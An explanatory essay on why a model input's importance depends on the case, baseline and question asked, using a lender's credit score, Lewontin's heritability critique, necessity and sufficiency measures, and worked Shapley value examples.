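# Why the importance of an input to a model's output is hard to state without a specific case

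## What it means for an input to matter to an output

Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. The people affected often want to know how much a fact about them counted, such as their income, their race or their years in one job. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of why that can be hard to say in general. A lending system turns down two applicants, the first because of payment history and the second because of insufficient income. A bank official who had named either factor in advance as the decisive one would have been wrong about one of the applicants.

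The paper, from a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The first lays out general rules, such as how gravity works or how to bake a cake, without mentioning any particular falling object or cake. The second gives the reasons for a particular decision, which is what someone asking about that decision wants. A lender could publish every rule in its system, and an applicant might still not know which rule led to her rejection.

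The group holds that a useful explanation of a decision answers at least one of three questions. The first is what the main factors were. Society often prescribes what a decision-maker must consider (a child's interests in a custody case) or must ignore (race in a criminal prosecution), and a list of factors in order of significance lets an outsider check whether the decision-maker followed these rules. The second is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. The answer helps most when information has both proper and improper uses; the group's example is race in college admissions. The third is why two similar-looking cases came out differently, or two different ones alike. A bank may properly let income settle a loan application, but people would object if it relied heavily on income for one applicant and only lightly for a similar one.

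Most disputes about whether a factor "matters" mix these questions up, and a few definitions help to keep them apart.

### The terms, with a lender as the example

A model is a rule, usually fitted to past data by a computer, that turns a set of inputs into an output. A lender's model, for example, turns an application into a score. Each piece of information in the application, such as income or years in the current job, is called a feature, or factor. A case is one complete set of values, such as all the information on one applicant's form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs, writes the model as a function $f$, the case as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, and the output as the number $f(x)$.

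Global importance is one figure for how much a feature matters over a whole population of cases. A common way to measure it for income is to shuffle the incomes among loan applicants, leave the rest of their forms unchanged, and record how much worse the model's predictions of repayment become. If they get no worse, the model was not using income for these people. FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit scores, publishes similar figures. Its *Introduction to Credit Scoring* puts payment history at about 35% of a score, amounts owed at 30%, length of credit history at 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types at 10% each. FICO adds that the importance of any factor depends on the information in the entire credit report. An application for new credit, for example, can have a greater effect on someone with few accounts or a short history. KeyBank also warns in its customer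 guide that the importance of the categories may vary from one person to another. So the 35% is a fair description of the scoring system over many people, but it is not necessarily the share of payment history in one borrower's score.

This borrower wants a local attribution, which is how much a feature contributed to the output in one case. An example is "Your income took six points off your score." That figure depends on a baseline, the input or set of inputs used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey list the usual candidates as an input of all zeros, the population average, a sample of real cases, or a reference suited to the data, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. Losing six points relative to the average applicant is a very different finding from losing six points relative to an applicant with no income.

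A counterfactual is a statement of what the output would have been if a given input had been different. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant while the named ones change. One refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, they note, since there may be several ways to reach the better outcome. They add that a counterfactual describes the system's behaviour and need not reflect reality, as when a person trusts someone more because he is a Capricorn. The star sign matters to that judgment, so the counterfactual is true whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty. Similarly, a credit model's score may change with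 income, but this does not show that income makes people repay.

The last pair of terms, ex ante and ex post, comes from law. An ex ante statement is made before any particular decision, such as "Income counts for a third of our score." An ex post statement is made after one, such as "We refused you because of your income." The timing matters less than it seems, because a lender could invent an applicant before taking any applications, fill in every line of the form, run the model, then change the income and run it again. That would give an exact answer about the invented applicant. The usual ex ante statement lacks a complete case like this one.

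### A score for which a general answer exists

Some models do allow an answer in the abstract. Suppose a lender computes

score = 3 × income + 2 × years employed,

with income in units of £10,000. This is an additive model: the output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature. One more unit of income adds 3 points for everyone, the rich and the poor, the new hire and the veteran. Nobody needs to see an application to know this, and no application could overturn it.

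The weights of 3 for income and 2 for years employed can't be compared directly, because they depend partly on the units. Had the lender recorded income in pounds, its weight would be 0.0003 and the scores would be the same. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, offers a measure that doesn't depend on units. It is the range over which the output moves as one feature varies across its possible values, with the others fixed at their values in the given case, divided by the full range of possible outputs. If incomes run from £20,000 to £120,000 and years employed from 0 to 30, income can move the score by 30 points and years employed by 60, and the full range is 90. Income then has an importance of one third and years employed of two thirds. In a linear model like this one, the result is the same for every case, so the local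 figure is also the global figure. The result still depends on the ranges of the features, so a lender whose customers all had between two and five years in their jobs would get a different split from the same formula.

So far the general answer holds up. It stops holding when an applicant asks what her income did to her own score. Främling keeps two words apart here. Importance, in his usage, belongs to the weight. Influence is the weight multiplied by the distance between the applicant's value and a reference value, usually the mean:

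$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

For a linear model this is also the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Främling's example is a student's average grade, where each course is weighted by its credits and each student has a grade in it. He argues that a course has no "influence" in this calculation until somebody brings in a reference group, such as the other students of that year.

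The same is true of the loan score. Suppose an applicant earns £60,000 and has been in her job for one year. She scores 20, and the pass mark is 25. The average applicant earns £50,000 and has been in the job for four years. Among applicants who only just pass, the averages are £70,000 and two years.

| Baseline | Contribution of income | Contribution of years employed | Her score minus the baseline's |
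|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (score 23) | 3 × (6 − 5) = +3 | 2 × (1 − 4) = −6 | −3 |
| Applicants who just passed (score 25) | 3 × (6 − 7) = −3 | 2 × (1 − 2) = −2 | −5 |

Her income helped her if she is compared with all applicants, and her short time in the job is the whole reason for her low score. If she is compared with those who just passed, income is the larger of two reasons. Both rows describe the same model and the same applicant, and the arithmetic is right in each.

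American lenders face this choice because they have to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official interpretation of the rule, and its *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a credit score. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. These are the two baselines in the table. The comment doesn't require any particular method, so with these invented figures one lender could properly list income first in its letter and another years employed.

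Comparing the first applicant with a second shows how an input's importance depends on the case. The second applicant earns £40,000, has ten years in his job, and scores 32. Against the average applicant, his income contributes −3 and hers +3, though the weight on income is 3 for both. If she asks why he passed and she did not, he becomes the baseline, and her higher income puts her 6 points ahead while her shorter employment puts her 18 behind. If she asks what would have got her the loan, the answer is about £16,700 more in income or two and a half more years in her job, because she was 5 points short. The three questions of Doshi-Velez and colleagues thus have three different answers for the same applicant, even though the formula is simple.

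The lender's decision isn't additive, even though the score is, because it depends on whether the score reaches the pass mark. Another £10,000 would add 3 points to the applicant's score, as it would to anyone's, but it wouldn't change the decision because he has already passed.

### The claim, stated in full

A feature's importance therefore depends on the model, the case or population of cases, the baseline and the question being asked. Someone who says only "income matters a lot" specifies none of these. The phrase works in ordinary speech because listeners often fill them in correctly without noticing.

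The question is the item that people most often leave out. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask what it would mean for a feature not to matter, and they find several answers. The feature may have no statistical association with the outcome, it may add no information once the other features are known, leaving it out may not reduce accuracy, the fitted function may ignore it, or an intervention that changes it may not change the outcome. They also give conditions under which some of these definitions coincide. If a researcher assigns a feature's values at random, for instance, it has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it. In lenders' data, where incomes are not assigned at random, a feature can meet one definition but not another.

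Nearly everyone agrees that race should not matter to a loan decision, but fairness criteria differ on what this means. One standard criterion requires predictions to be statistically independent of race across all applicants. Another requires this independence separately among applicants who repay and among those who do not. A third requires that changing an applicant's race, along with whatever follows from that change, leave the distribution of predictions the same. Raskutti and colleagues treat these as different ways for the same attribute to be irrelevant, and they connect this to earlier proofs that a model cannot in general meet several fairness criteria at once. A lender's claim that race plays no part in its model therefore can't be checked until the lender specifies which criterion it means.

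A general statement that a model does not use a feature does apply to every case. If a function does not depend on a feature anywhere, then it does not depend on it near any particular applicant, as Raskutti and colleagues set out in their definitions. For example, FICO states that its scores do not consider income, so each borrower can conclude that income was not used in her own score (although a lender may still look at it separately). But knowing that a feature affects the output for some applicants is not enough to tell whether it affected the output for a particular one.

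Stating an input's importance also requires specifying the population. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines importance at this level as the value that a feature provides for predicting the outcome under a given distribution of cases. Even the simplest version of this definition, whether the best prediction depends on the feature at all, covers only combinations of inputs that can occur in that population, so the answer may change with the population. If all applicants earn the same salary, shuffling their incomes doesn't change the model's error, so income has zero global importance by that measure, even though the 3 is still in the formula.

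The same difficulty arises with human judgments. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with people who judged which of two patients should receive a kidney. One participant put more weight on years on the waiting list in one comparison than in another, because in the first the patients were closer on everything else. A rule with fixed weights could give the same impression, since waiting time decides the choice whenever the other differences are small. Two other participants counted a patient's dependent children only if the children, or the patient, were young, which no fixed weight can reproduce. These two could have truthfully said in advance that dependents mattered to them, but anyone predicting their choice between two particular patients would also have needed to know the ages.

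There are several kinds of evidence on how far such dependence goes in real models. Some researchers start from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and work out mathematically what a single figure has to leave out. Others hold the model and the case fixed and examine how the attribution still changes with the choice of baseline or method. Sarpong and Commey summarize that literature by saying "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Researchers have also trained many models on the same data, kept those of nearly equal accuracy, and compared how much each relies on a given feature. Others test whether the methods recover the right answer on artificial data, where the experimenter wrote the rule and so knows which inputs count. In experiments on language models, researchers change a phrase or a fact in a prompt and record what happens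 to the output. Practitioners' reports and the law on explaining decisions add evidence about how people use statements of importance.

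## The mathematical argument from interactions between inputs

The additive score gave every applicant 3 points for each extra £10,000 of income. Suppose the lender replaces it with

score = 20 + 50 × H × I,

where H is 1 for a clean payment record and 0 for a record with missed payments, and I is 1 for sufficient income and 0 for insufficient income. The pass mark is 50. There are four possible applicants.

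| Payment record | Income | Score | If only the payment record changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (H = 1) | Sufficient (I = 1) | 70 | Score falls by 50 |
| Clean (H = 1) | Insufficient (I = 0) | 20 | No change |
| Missed payments (H = 0) | Sufficient (I = 1) | 20 | Score rises by 50 |
| Missed payments (H = 0) | Insufficient (I = 0) | 20 | No change |

A clean payment record adds 50 points for an applicant with sufficient income, enough to decide the application, but adds nothing for an applicant with insufficient income. The lender can say exactly how much payment history counts for either group, but no single answer covers both.

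The lender could report an average. If half the applicants have sufficient income, a clean record is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25 points on average, though it is worth either 50 or 0 to any one applicant. This average is how much the mean score would rise if every applicant went from missed payments to a clean record. It also depends on who applies. The average is 45 points if 90% of applicants have sufficient income and 5 if 10% do, so a lender that opened a branch in a poorer town would find payment history less important there, even with the same formula.

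An average can also hide an effect completely. Suppose the score is 80 when H and I match and 20 when they differ. A fraud check might work this way if H meant that the form lists an employer and I meant that the bank statement shows a salary, though no sensible lender would treat payment records like this. Changing H from 0 to 1 now raises the score by 60 when I is 1 and lowers it by 60 when I is 0. With half the applicants in each group, the average effect is zero, the same as for a feature that the model ignores, even though changing H moves every applicant's score by 60 points. If 90% of applicants have I = 1, the average is +48, and if 10% do, it is −48.

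### When a single figure exists

A feature's effect is the same in every case only if the function has the form

$$f(x) = g(x_i) + h(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the feature in question and $x_{-i}$ stands for all the others. If the function has this form, changing $x_i$ from one value to another changes only $g$, so the other features drop out of the difference. The converse also holds. If the difference never depends on the other features, then $f$ equals its value at some fixed $x_i$ plus a term in $x_i$ alone, which is the same form again.

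For two yes-or-no features, the test is to compute $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, which is the effect of H when I is 1 minus its effect when I is 0. The result is 0 for any additive score, 70 − 20 − 20 + 20 = 50 for the lender's product, and 80 − 20 − 20 + 80 = 120 for the matching rule.

The functional analysis of variance extends this to any number of features. Wassily Hoeffding published the decomposition behind it in 1948, and Ilya Sobol built measures of importance on it in the 1990s. It writes a function as a constant, plus one term for each feature, plus one for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the features together:

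$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1 \ldots d}(x_1, \ldots, x_d)$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average output. The main effect $f_i(x_i)$ is the average output among cases that have the value $x_i$, minus $f_0$. The pair term $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ is the average output among cases that have both $x_i$ and $x_j$, minus $f_0$ and both main effects.

Suppose that half the applicants in the product score have clean records and half have sufficient income, independently of each other. The average score is 32.5, and a clean record and sufficient income each have a main effect of +12.5. The last term in each of the following sums is the interaction, which belongs to the two features jointly. An applicant with both scores 32.5 + 12.5 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 70, and one with a clean record but insufficient income scores 32.5 + 12.5 − 12.5 − 12.5 = 20. Shapley values divide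 the interaction equally between the two features, but that division is a convention. Only the main effects can be stated feature by feature without one.

If the inputs vary independently, the variance of the output splits in the same way, and each term gets a share of it. These are the shares for the product score when half the applicants have clean records:

| Applicants with sufficient income | Payment record alone | Income alone | Interaction |
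|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

So payment history explains 5%, a third or four fifths of the variation in scores, depending on who applies. Sobol's other measure, the total index, counts a feature's main effect plus every interaction it takes part in. With half the applicants in each group, the total index is 67% for payment history and 67% for income. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

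For the matching rule, with the same half-and-half applicants, both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. A list of each feature's separate importance would therefore show two zeros. The number of joint terms also grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 20 features has 20 main effects, 190 pair terms and more than a million terms in all, although most of them may be negligible.

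### The average curve and the curves behind it

Analysts often draw a feature's effect instead of giving one number for it. Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. To draw one for payment history, an analyst sets H to 0 on every form in a data set, leaves the rest of each form alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. She then sets H to 1 on every form and averages again. For a feature with many values, such as age, she repeats this along its range and joins the points:

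$$\text{PD}_i(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} f\left(v, x^{(s)}_{-i}\right)$$

Here $x^{(s)}_{-i}$ is everything on form $s$ except the plotted feature. For the product score with half the applicants in each income group, the plot rises from 20 to 45. For the matching rule, it is a flat line at 50, which an analyst could easily take to mean that the feature has no effect.

Individual conditional expectation curves, which Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2015, show one line for each case. For the product score, half the lines are flat at 20 and the other half climb from 20 to 70. For the matching rule, half climb from 20 to 80 and half fall from 80 to 20. The partial dependence plot is the average of these lines. Where the lines are parallel, the feature enters the model additively and the average curve has the same shape as each case's line.

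A lender can draw the individual curves in advance, just as it could run its model on an invented applicant. But an applicant has to know the rest of her form to tell which curve applies to her.

### Lewontin's argument about causes

Geneticists had this dispute long before anyone was explaining machine learning models. The analysis of variance divides a trait's variation in a population into parts associated with different factors, and heritability is the fraction associated with genetic differences. Bourrat, a philosopher of biology, recounts that in 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from high heritability estimates that genes predominantly determine intelligence. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), which critics of heritability still rely on.

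Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But suppose one man makes the mortar while his partner sets the bricks. Comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would then be an absurd way to measure what each man contributed. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to say how much of a plant's height comes from fertilizer and how much from water. When causes interact, he argues, nobody can say how much of a single outcome each one caused. The same is true of the applicant who scores 70, because her record and income together gave her 50 points that neither would have given her alone.

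Scientists had tried to get around this by studying populations. They asked how much of the variation in height went with variation in genes and how much with variation in environment, instead of how much of one person's height came from genes. According to Lewontin, this is a different question. He calls it a local analysis because the answer depends on which genes and environments the population has. A small genetic variance may mean that the genes have little effect on the trait, or that nearly everyone has the same genes. Payment history's share of the variance goes from 5% to 82% in the table above for the same reason.

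He wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table giving the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. The lender's table of four applicants is a norm of reaction. In one of his hypothetical examples, he draws two genotypes as lines across a range of temperatures. Both lines rise and they cross, so neither genotype is better over the full range. If the population lives mostly at low temperatures, an analysis of variance will find a strong effect of genotype and hardly any interaction, although over the full range there is a strong interaction and no overall effect of genotype.

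Lewontin also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, although people tend to assume it will reduce it. The product score is an example. With half the applicants in each group, the variance of the scores is about 469. If all the applicants had sufficient income, the variance would rise to 625, because everyone's payment record would then count. It would drop to zero if everyone's income were insufficient. You can't predict either result from the original shares of a third each.

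His real example comes from fruit flies. Dobzhansky and Spassky had measured how well larvae of different genotypes survived at three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly at all three, but most of the lines plotting survival against temperature cross, and some genotypes were much more sensitive to temperature than others.

He allows one exception, when the effects are additive. The lines are then parallel, the mix of the population doesn't matter, and the analysis of variance does describe how the causes work.

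### The replies to Lewontin

Bourrat describes a consensus among philosophers of biology that heritability has minimal causal implications and is misleading when used to explain how an individual developed. Robert Northcott extended the criticism, arguing that the analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring the strength of causes at all. Others think Lewontin went too far.

Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, accepts that heritability is local but denies that this makes it causally irrelevant. He compares it with the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Researchers drew that conclusion from an association that remained after they controlled for other factors, without knowing everything about the mechanism. A heritability above zero is also an association. If changing the genetic differences alone would change the differences in the trait, then two other marks of causation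 are present, because one can manipulate the outcome through the cause and the outcome would have been different without it. Egeland thinks this raises the probability that genes play some causal role. He assumes that genes and environment don't interact strongly and that certain genotypes have no large tendency to end up in certain environments, and he says researchers have to judge case by case whether these assumptions hold.

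His conclusion is much weaker than a claim about how much genes matter. Its converse also does not hold, because under the matching rule a feature that affects every applicant has a share of zero. Egeland agrees with Lewontin about individuals, writing that if someone weighs 70 kg, it makes no sense to attribute 50 kg to genes and 20 kg to environment.

Another reply keeps the causal reading but specifies an intervention. In *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, Bourrat interprets heritability in the standard model as the effect that eliminating genetic differences would have on the trait's variance. He finds that the analysis of variance gets this figure wrong when there is interaction, but that an explicit causal model can still be used to calculate the effect of a particular intervention and to answer questions about individuals.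 In *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, he argues that the locality problem arises at least partly because the relation itself is unstable and changes with the background conditions. For the lender, this means replacing "How much does payment history matter?" with something like "What would happen to these applicants' scores if all their records were clean?"

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate the effects in an analysis of variance from measurable genetic and environmental factors, which obscures how hard it is to get from the effects to the factors. The objection is fair for crops and flies, where the measurable factors behind a difference between varieties are often unknown. It has less force for a lender's model, whose inputs are written on the application form.

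Lewontin points out that nobody can measure human norms of reaction for complex traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. A lender, by contrast, can run its model on as many versions of a form as it likes, so it never has to guess from the variation among past applicants whether income changes the effect of payment history. But even the complete table does not determine how to divide the 50 joint points between the two features.

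### Necessary and sufficient factors

The four applicants do support a general statement, that anyone with missed payments is refused whatever their income. This is true for any mix of applicants, and it doesn't assign payment history a share of the score.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn such statements into probabilities. Let $c$ be a factor, such as having a clean record, and $y$ an outcome, such as approval. The factor's sufficiency is the probability of the outcome among cases that have the factor, and its necessity is the probability of the factor among cases that have the outcome:

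$$PS(c, y) = P(y \mid c), \qquad PN(c, y) = P(c \mid y)$$

Under the product score, every approved applicant has a clean record, so the necessity of a clean record for approval is 1. Its sufficiency is 0.5 if half the applicants have sufficient income, 0.9 if 90% do, and 0.1 if 10% do. Changing the population therefore changes how far a clean record suffices for approval, but not whether it is necessary.

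A more familiar definition of necessity is how often the outcome fails when the factor is missing. Watson and colleagues compare this with their own definition using an invented table of 100 loan applicants, half of them with a university degree. The bank approves 5 of the graduates and 10 of the others. Only a third of the successful applicants have degrees, so on Watson and colleagues' definition a degree is mostly unnecessary for a loan. But 80% of the people without degrees were refused, so on the other definition a degree is very necessary. They argue that the 80% instead measures how far lacking a degree is sufficient for a refusal. Their reading seems right for someone who wants to know whether there are other routes to approval.

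For a single case, they restrict the probabilities to a chosen context, which contains at least the applicant and a baseline. For their invented applicant, Anne, the baseline can be anything from one very similar person who got the loan to all successful applicants. The explanation becomes more general as the baseline includes more people, and they treat local and global explanations as the ends of one scale.

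Suppose we compare each applicant refused under the product score with the applicant who scored 70. A clean record is sufficient to reverse the decision for the applicant who has enough income but has missed payments. Enough income would do the same for the applicant who has a clean record but earns too little. The applicant who has neither needs both, and changing only one would not help her. The search procedure LENS looks for sets of changes like these, keeping those that reach a chosen level of sufficiency and that the user likes best. Anne might prefer saving more to taking a degree, even if either would get her the loan.

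They also found a three-way interaction in a neural network they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The network wrongly classed the text "read book forget movie" as positive. Replacing any one of "read", "forget" and "movie" with the word "plate" made the prediction negative, and the three words together were enough to make it positive. So the prediction depended on each of the three words, but their effects can't be added up.

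They tested LENS against SHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values, on German credit data and spam emails. At every number of features they tried, the best set from LENS was more sufficient for the model's prediction than SHAP's highest-ranked features. This is unsurprising, because only LENS selects for sufficiency, but it means that the features with the largest individual scores need not be the ones that together produce the prediction. LENS can require a lot of computation, since the number of sets to search can double with each added feature. Its designers say that data such as images would need substantial preparation before LENS could handle them.

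### Six ways for a feature to act in one case

Necessity and sufficiency start from a decision with two outcomes. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) instead works with the model's score and labels each feature's effect on it in a given case. The method is a local version of case-based feature importance, which he earlier proposed as a measure over a whole data set.

It compares the applicant with background cases, usually drawn at random from the training data. For payment history and one background case, the method runs the model on the applicant's own form, on her form with the other person's payment record, on the other person's form with her payment record, and on the other person's own form. The differences between these four outputs, averaged over many background cases, give the following quantities:

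- The in-context effect is the applicant's own output minus the output for her form with the other record.
- The standalone effect is the output for the other person's form with her record, minus the output for that person's own form.
- The effect of the rest is the output for her form with the other record, minus the output for the other person's own form.
- The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. It is zero if the feature enters the model additively.

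These are the results for payment history in the product score, against a background with half the people in each group.

| Applicant | Standalone | In context | Rest | Interaction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, sufficient income | +12.5 | +25 | +12.5 | +12.5 | Amplified |
| Clean record, insufficient income | +12.5 | 0 | −12.5 | −12.5 | Gated |
| Missed payments, sufficient income | −12.5 | −25 | +12.5 | −12.5 | Amplified |
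| Missed payments, insufficient income | −12.5 | 0 | −12.5 | +12.5 | Redundant |

An effect is amplified if the context makes it stronger, as sufficient income does here. The two applicants with insufficient income both have an in-context effect of zero, but for different reasons. The first has a clean record that would help if her income were sufficient, so its effect is gated, meaning that the context switches it off. The second has missed payments that would normally lower her score, but her income already keeps it at 20, so the missed payments are redundant. A feature can also be inactive if it has no relevant effect, standalone if it acts the same way in and out of context, or reversed if its effect changes direction. The matching rule gives reversed effects if 90% of people have I = 1, because H = 1 then adds 24 points on its own but subtracts 30 on a form with I = 0.

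An interaction value on its own doesn't distinguish gated features from redundant ones. Oh gives an example where an "or" rule with both inputs on and an "and" rule with one input off have the same pairwise Shapley interaction, −0.25. In tests on models fitted to artificial data, the sign and size of interaction values never distinguished the two. Oh's labels identified about three quarters of each kind, and 86% to 88% of all cases. His rules worked about as well with Shapley-type quantities in place of his own, so the gain comes from also looking at the effect of the rest. He claims no advantage in detecting interactions, and he did not test whether the labels help people.

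His medical insurance example uses real data and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts patients' charges. Smoking has a large standalone effect, and the context adds or subtracts an amount that depends on body-mass index (BMI). This interaction averages about +$7,200 for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and −$8,800 for those below 30. The first figure comes from only seven patients, but the change of sign at 30 is clear in his results. "Smoking raises the prediction a lot" is true of this model in general, but how much it does so for a particular smoker depends on their BMI.

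### Are real models nearly additive?

Someone could accept this arithmetic and reply that lenders don't use matching rules. If interactions in real models are small, a general statement of importance will be roughly right for nearly everyone. Many evolutionary biologists take a similar view of their own subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry, they generally assume that interactions are small and that additive genetic variance matters most for evolution.

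Lewontin answers several arguments for assuming that effects are additive. He calls it a prejudice to assume additivity because it is simple. Others defend it as a first approximation, but that works only near the point of approximation, which here is the population average. Others measure the interaction, find it small and conclude that the effects are additive. The product score shows why that conclusion can be wrong. When 90% of applicants have sufficient income, the interaction accounts for only 9% of the variance. An analyst might well ignore the interaction and tell every applicant that a clean record is worth 45 points. That is 5 points too low for applicants with sufficient income, which may be tolerable, but 45 points too high for the other 10%.

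Oh measured how strong interactions are in practice by training six types of model on six data sets, covering subjects such as income, house prices, diabetes and bicycle hire. Interactions accounted for 42% to 79% of the explained effect. By the same measure, they account for 50% of the product score when half the applicants are in each group, so these models look about as interactive as an example built to show interactions.

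There are reasons to discount the figures. The measure takes the absolute size of each interaction before averaging, so opposing interactions add up, while opposing standalone effects can cancel. Oh also warns that tree-based models change in steps, so a single comparison can appear to show an interaction even where a feature acts additively. And he explained only ten cases for each combination of data set and model.

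Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. For yes-or-no predictions, Oh measured effects on the predicted probability. A model can be additive in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and still show interactions in probability, because one extra unit of log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 95% chance only to 98%. A lender with such a model could state the importance of income exactly in log-odds, but the effect of income on the probability would still depend on the applicant's other inputs.

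Steps and probabilities cannot explain all of the result, however. For three of the data sets, the models predict quantities, such as house prices, and two of the model types, neural networks and support vector machines, have no steps. When those two types were used on those three data sets, the share still ranged from 48% to 66%. This is only one study and its measure is biased upward, but it does not support the idea that additivity is normal.

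He also recorded how often an interaction was active at all, counting every feature in every case, and these figures are more favorable to the objection. The rate was 78% to 90% for house prices in California, where location features act jointly, but 7% to 17% for two other data sets, census data on income and house prices in Ames, Iowa. Those rates are probably low partly because he turned each category into its own yes-or-no column, which left many columns with little effect. Within each data set, the rate was similar across the different types of model. So whether a general statement of importance is enough seems to depend more on the subject than on the choice of model, and a lender would have to check this on its own data.

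## Why a single case can still give several answers

Even for a single applicant, the importance of payment history can have several correct values. Under the product score 20 + 50 × H × I, an applicant with missed payments and sufficient income (H = 0, I = 1) scores 20, and the lender turns her down. Although her form is complete and the formula is known, the lender could tell her that her payment record lowered her score by 50 points, by 18.75 points, or not at all, and each figure would be a correctly computed Shapley value.

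### Working out a Shapley value by hand

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. The partners join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the total increases when they join. That increase depends on who has already joined, so the method averages it over every possible order of joining.

In a model, the features take the place of the partners. A feature "joins" when the model receives the applicant's own value for it, and until then the model runs on a stand-in value. For feature $i$,

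$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have the applicant's own values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

With two features, there are only two orders in which to put in the applicant's values. Suppose the stand-ins come from the four types of applicant, all equally common. Before any of her own values are put in, the average score is 32.5. Putting in only her missed payments lowers it to 20, whatever the income. Putting in only her sufficient income raises it to 45, because half of the stand-in records are clean. With both in place, it is 20.

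| Order of joining | Payment record | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Record, then income | 20 − 32.5 = −12.5 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Income, then record | 20 − 45 = −25 | 45 − 32.5 = +12.5 |
| Average | −18.75 | +6.25 |

The averages add up to −12.5, the gap between her score and the average score. But the lender doesn't have to compare her with the average applicant. It could use any one of the four types as the baseline:

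| Baseline | Baseline's score | Payment record | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, sufficient income | 70 | −50 | 0 |
| Clean record, insufficient income | 20 | −25 | +25 |
| Missed payments, sufficient income | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments, insufficient income | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 32.5 | −18.75 | +6.25 |

The last row is the average of the four above it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this holds for any model, provided the stand-ins don't depend on the applicant's own values.

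So a case fixes the inputs but not the baseline. An applicant who asks why she was refused when others were approved needs the first row. A lender that reported the fourth row would tell her that her record contributed nothing, although a clean record would have got her the loan. The arithmetic in that row is right, since she and the baseline applicant both have missed payments and both score 20, but it doesn't answer her question.

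People often defend Shapley values by citing a theorem that no other way of dividing a total meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function $v$. Some researchers retrain the model without the missing features, some replace those features with the values from a single baseline case, and some average over a data set. Sundararajan and Najmi write that the results differ greatly, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

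### Filling in the missing inputs

Averaging over a data set raises another problem. When the four types of applicant are equally common, income and payment record are unrelated. In a real population they would probably be correlated. Suppose 40% of applicants have a clean record and sufficient income, 40% have neither, and 10% fall into each of the mixed types. The average score is now 40.

The applicant with missed payments and sufficient income can have two sets of Shapley values, even though the population, the model and her form are the same in both. Calculating these values requires the model's average score when only her sufficient income is given, and there are two ways to fill in the payment record. Drawing records from all applicants, half of whom have clean ones, gives an average score of 45. Drawing them only from applicants with sufficient income, 80% of whom have clean ones,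 gives 60.

| How to fill in the missing input | Payment record | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the known one | −22.5 | +2.5 | −20 |
| Consistently with the known one | −30 | +10 | −20 |

Researchers call the values in the first row marginal or interventional, and those in the second conditional or observational, but usage varies. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), for instance, uses "interventional" for a different procedure, which fills in missing inputs according to the causal relations among the features.

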